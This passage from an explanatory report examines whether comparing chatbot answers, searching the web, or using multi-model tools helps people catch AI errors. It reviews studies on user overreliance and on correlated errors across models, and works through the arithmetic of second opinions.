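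Consistency was more useful with a smaller model instructed to reason step by step. Its usual answer was right 72% of the time when the model was consistent and 58% of the time overall. These questions are far harder than most that people ask, and the models date from 2025, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use of current chatbots. But a user who repeats a question would have no simple way to know which of the two models their chatbot resembles.

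### Free access to other sources

In ordinary life, people can also leave the chatbot and look elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded what 199 participants did when they had that option. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question appeared beside an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, with links to sources. For each participant, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, in a random arrangement.

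Participants could send the chatbot further messages, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Many people did check, but some checked far more often than others. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages on all six questions, 54 on some and 63 on none. Liao and Sundar found a similar split when they made a checking tool optional. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited came from the chatbot's links, so those who checked almost always searched for themselves.

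Whether the chatbot's answer was correct made no measurable difference to whether people messaged it, consulted another AI or visited an ordinary web page. The best predictor of these choices was how much they trusted chatbots in general. People with high trust were less likely to look at other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. If people decide whether to check before they notice anything wrong, access to other sources mainly helps those who were already cautious.

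Participants still relied too much on the chatbot. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. Some of that gap is the benefit of good advice. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have answered correctly without seeing its mistake.

Some people relied on the chatbot too little. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, which helped when the answer was wrong but hurt when it was right. People who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Those who knew more technical terms, such as "hallucination", did better when it was wrong, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

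### Why a second AI seemed to help

People who consulted other AI sources, such as another chatbot or a search engine's AI summary, gave more correct answers. Visiting ordinary web pages made no difference. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking with another AI can be a good strategy, but their analysis also gives a reason for caution.

People chose for themselves whether to use a second AI, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as motivation or skill at searching. The researchers therefore tested separately whether people who used a source more than others did were more accurate, and whether a given person was more accurate on the questions where they used the source more than they usually did.

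| Source | People who used it more than others | Questions where a person used it more than usual |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI tools | More accurate | No difference |
| Ordinary web pages | No difference | No difference |
| More messages to the same chatbot | No clear difference | Slightly more accurate |

If a second AI's answer improved accuracy directly, we would expect a person to do better on the questions where they consulted it more. The estimate for that comparison was almost exactly zero, so the higher accuracy may reflect the kind of person who uses several AI tools. This isn't proof, because people may have turned to a second AI on the questions they found hardest, which would hide a real benefit.

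Using other AI sources did not significantly predict accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. It did when the chatbot was right, so its clearest association was with people keeping a correct answer. To find out whether a second AI helps, researchers would have to show its answer to a randomly chosen half of participants.

The poor result for web search should also be read with care, because the researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. They then used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. On the forest question, for example, the chatbot wrongly named French Guiana, which has a lot of forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. Someone who searched could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake. Search would probably do better on questions where the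 web doesn't repeat the chatbot's error.

Most participants said they looked for agreement between sources when choosing an answer. That is sensible if the sources make different mistakes, but the chatbot and search engine in this experiment often made the same one. The sample may also be unusual, because most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension.

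In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that even lengthy research can strengthen a wrong belief. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

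After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer. Their confidence rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less. Many reasoned that the answer must be correct because they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when a layperson doesn't know where to look for a contradiction. Half of the participants also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but they did no better than the others. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one.

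Participants ended up correct on 73% to 74% of the questions, while GPT-4 alone was correct on 75%. They would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer, saving roughly 16 hours each. However, these were specialist subjects. A homeowner who spends 20 minutes looking up a government grant is much more likely to find a clear answer.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

The value of a second opinion depends on how often the two advisers make the same mistake. If each adviser gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. They therefore agree in 68% of cases, and their shared answer is wrong in 4 ÷ 68 = 5.9% of those.

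Two advisers' errors often coincide, and correlation measures how closely. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when two equally accurate advisers always fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula. For two advisers with the same error rate *p* and a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.6, that is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

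| Correlation between errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Share wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 4 | 32 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.6 | 73.6 | 13.6 | 12.8 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

Agreement is therefore somewhat reassuring even at a correlation of 0.6, since it lowers the risk of error from 20% to 15.6%. But a user who assumed the errors were independent would think the risk was under 6%. Shared errors also make the advisers disagree less often, so users get fewer warnings. Disagreement exposes about 6 of the first adviser's 20 mistakes at a correlation of 0.6, compared with 16 when errors are independent.

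When the two advisers disagree, each is right half the time, so the user can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right. Someone who always sides with the first will still be wrong on 20% of all questions. To gain anything, the user has to investigate further or ask someone else. Following the majority of three independent advisers would cut the error rate to 10.4%.

Agreement between two advisers is stronger evidence on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no questions. Two advisers who independently get a date wrong, for example, will seldom give the same wrong date. Much of this advantage disappears when a popular misconception leads both to the same wrong answer.

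A second opinion may also help more with omissions than with errors. Suppose two chatbots each fail to mention a heating grant 40% of the time. If the omissions are independent, a homeowner who reads both answers will miss the grant 16% of the time, but if they have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about 30%. The homeowner also doesn't have to decide which chatbot to believe, because if either one mentions the grant, they can look it up. Comparison could therefore be more useful than the experiments suggest, since most of them used questions with a single correct answer.

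### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured the correlation between models' errors in several ways and found it well above zero. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. The correlation ranged from 0.16 for the least similar pair to 0.60 for the most similar, which is the figure used in the example above. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

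With this correlation, the panel of nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* counted as about 2.2 independent votes by a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39). By the same formula, two models with that correlation would count as about 1.4.

Gorbett and colleagues compared how 15 freely available models of very different sizes judged whether statements were true. The errors in the models' written verdicts were only weakly correlated, at 0.25 on average. But in the worst results, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false.

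Choosing models from different developers may do little to prevent both from accepting the same false statement. Gorbett and colleagues tested such pairings using signals from inside the models instead of their written answers. With one method of reading those signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so using a second model that makes different mistakes may not help if it also makes more of them.

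Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. They also found that more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. So as models improve, a second one may have fewer mistakes to catch but also catch a smaller share of them.

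Ding's exploratory comparison of GPT and Claude models also suggests this, since smaller models from the two companies chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the highest figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough. An event that surprises everyone also makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters reasoned separately. Still, the gap suggests that asking three chatbots what will happen to gas prices is much less informative than asking three people who know the subject.

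*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that how often they all failed on the same question depended heavily on the answer format. On open-ended mathematics and programming tasks, every model got some of the same questions wrong, and no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on those. On multiple-choice tests, at least one model was almost always right. Lucky guesses may explain part of that, because the same science questions produced shared failures when the models had to write their own answers. Users mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the open-ended results are probably closer to their situation.

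### Shared opinions

Models can also share opinions and omissions, which are harder to count than errors. The Waterloo audit found that six chatbots mostly leaned the same way on policy dilemmas. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence, including a study in which language models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers and produced consensus on questions that divide real philosophers. Someone who asked several models about such a question could conclude that experts had settled it.

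Other evidence in the same review is more supportive of comparing models. A study of 19 models found that they tended to reflect their creators' ideologies, so a second model from a developer in another country may offer a different view. Gazzetta's *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool* reports from its own research that the Chinese model DeepSeek gave better advice on organising workers than Western models did, though it also distorted some results against workers' interests. A user would have learned something from reading both kinds of answer, but relying on either model for everything would have misled them.

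### Tools that show several answers

AIdas, the prototype that Gazzetta describes, sends one question to several models and displays their answers side by side. Next to each answer, it lists the pages the model searched and the ones it cited. Users can also compare wordings, for example by asking which country started the war in Ukraine and then asking the models to explain how Ukraine and NATO were responsible. A model that rejects the premise of the second question depends less on the user's wording than one that accepts it.

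This lets one person run a small audit, and the tool can save the results so that users notice if a model's answers change later. Hsee's work on comparison gives some reason to expect people to notice more when answers are side by side. But Gazzetta reports no trial with users, so it's unclear whether they detect more slant or are falsely reassured when several models lean the same way.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a cheaper design in which a chatbot replies in several voices at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact-checker. One model would typically write all the replies, so the voices would share the same training and gaps. By Goldman's test for second opinions, agreement among them therefore adds little. The sceptic could still raise an objection that a single friendly answer would leave out.

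The evidence that giving users something to compare helps them is weak. Before their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5. Those who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw its arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against also looked promising, but the groups were small.

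Extra voices can also increase persuasion. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than one agent did. They warn that voices that all favour the same view could increase the pressure to conform. For example, an energy supplier could create four characters who each recommend its tariff for a different reason, and a customer might mistake them for independent opinions.

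A different kind of tool gives people the underlying evidence. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension for checking statistics in news articles. It offers an automatic AI verdict and an AI chat, along with a table of the original data and a way to draw charts from it. In a trial with 22 people, some started with the AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, some did the reverse, and others used both together. Participants checked the AI's conclusions mainly with charts.

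Participants trusted the AI more when several tools agreed and less when its outputs were inconsistent. Judging the AI by agreement is more reasonable here than with ten replies from one model, because a chart of the original figures isn't affected by the model's mistakes. But the trial was exploratory and had no comparison group. The extension also works only when the data behind an article is available, and most questions about boilers or politics have no such dataset.

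Users can also test a chatbot without any special tool by asking a question both ways round. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a model accepts both, the user can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. The homeowner could ask in one conversation whether a heat pump would be cheaper to run than a boiler, and in another whether a boiler would be cheaper. If the chatbot said yes both times, the homeowner would know there was a problem. However, a model that is consistently wrong would pass the test, so passing is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

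### What comparison costs

All of these methods take time, and the benefit shrinks as chatbots improve. If two chatbots are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they will disagree on about 4 questions in 100, and the first chatbot will be wrong in about 2 of those. If it takes two minutes to get and read a second answer, checking all 100 questions would take more than three hours. That would expose about two of the first chatbot's five errors, and the user would still have to work out which of the four disagreements were the first chatbot's mistakes.

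That is a poor use of time for recipes, but it makes more sense for the homeowner, who has to choose a heating system once and will pay thousands for it. A chatbot could reserve second answers for questions like that, where mistakes are expensive and feedback is poor.

If developers show the second answer automatically, it will reach people like the 63 participants who never visited an ordinary web page. But everyone will have more to read, and the early experiment with Nobel laureates suggests that the benefit can disappear with three answers instead of two.
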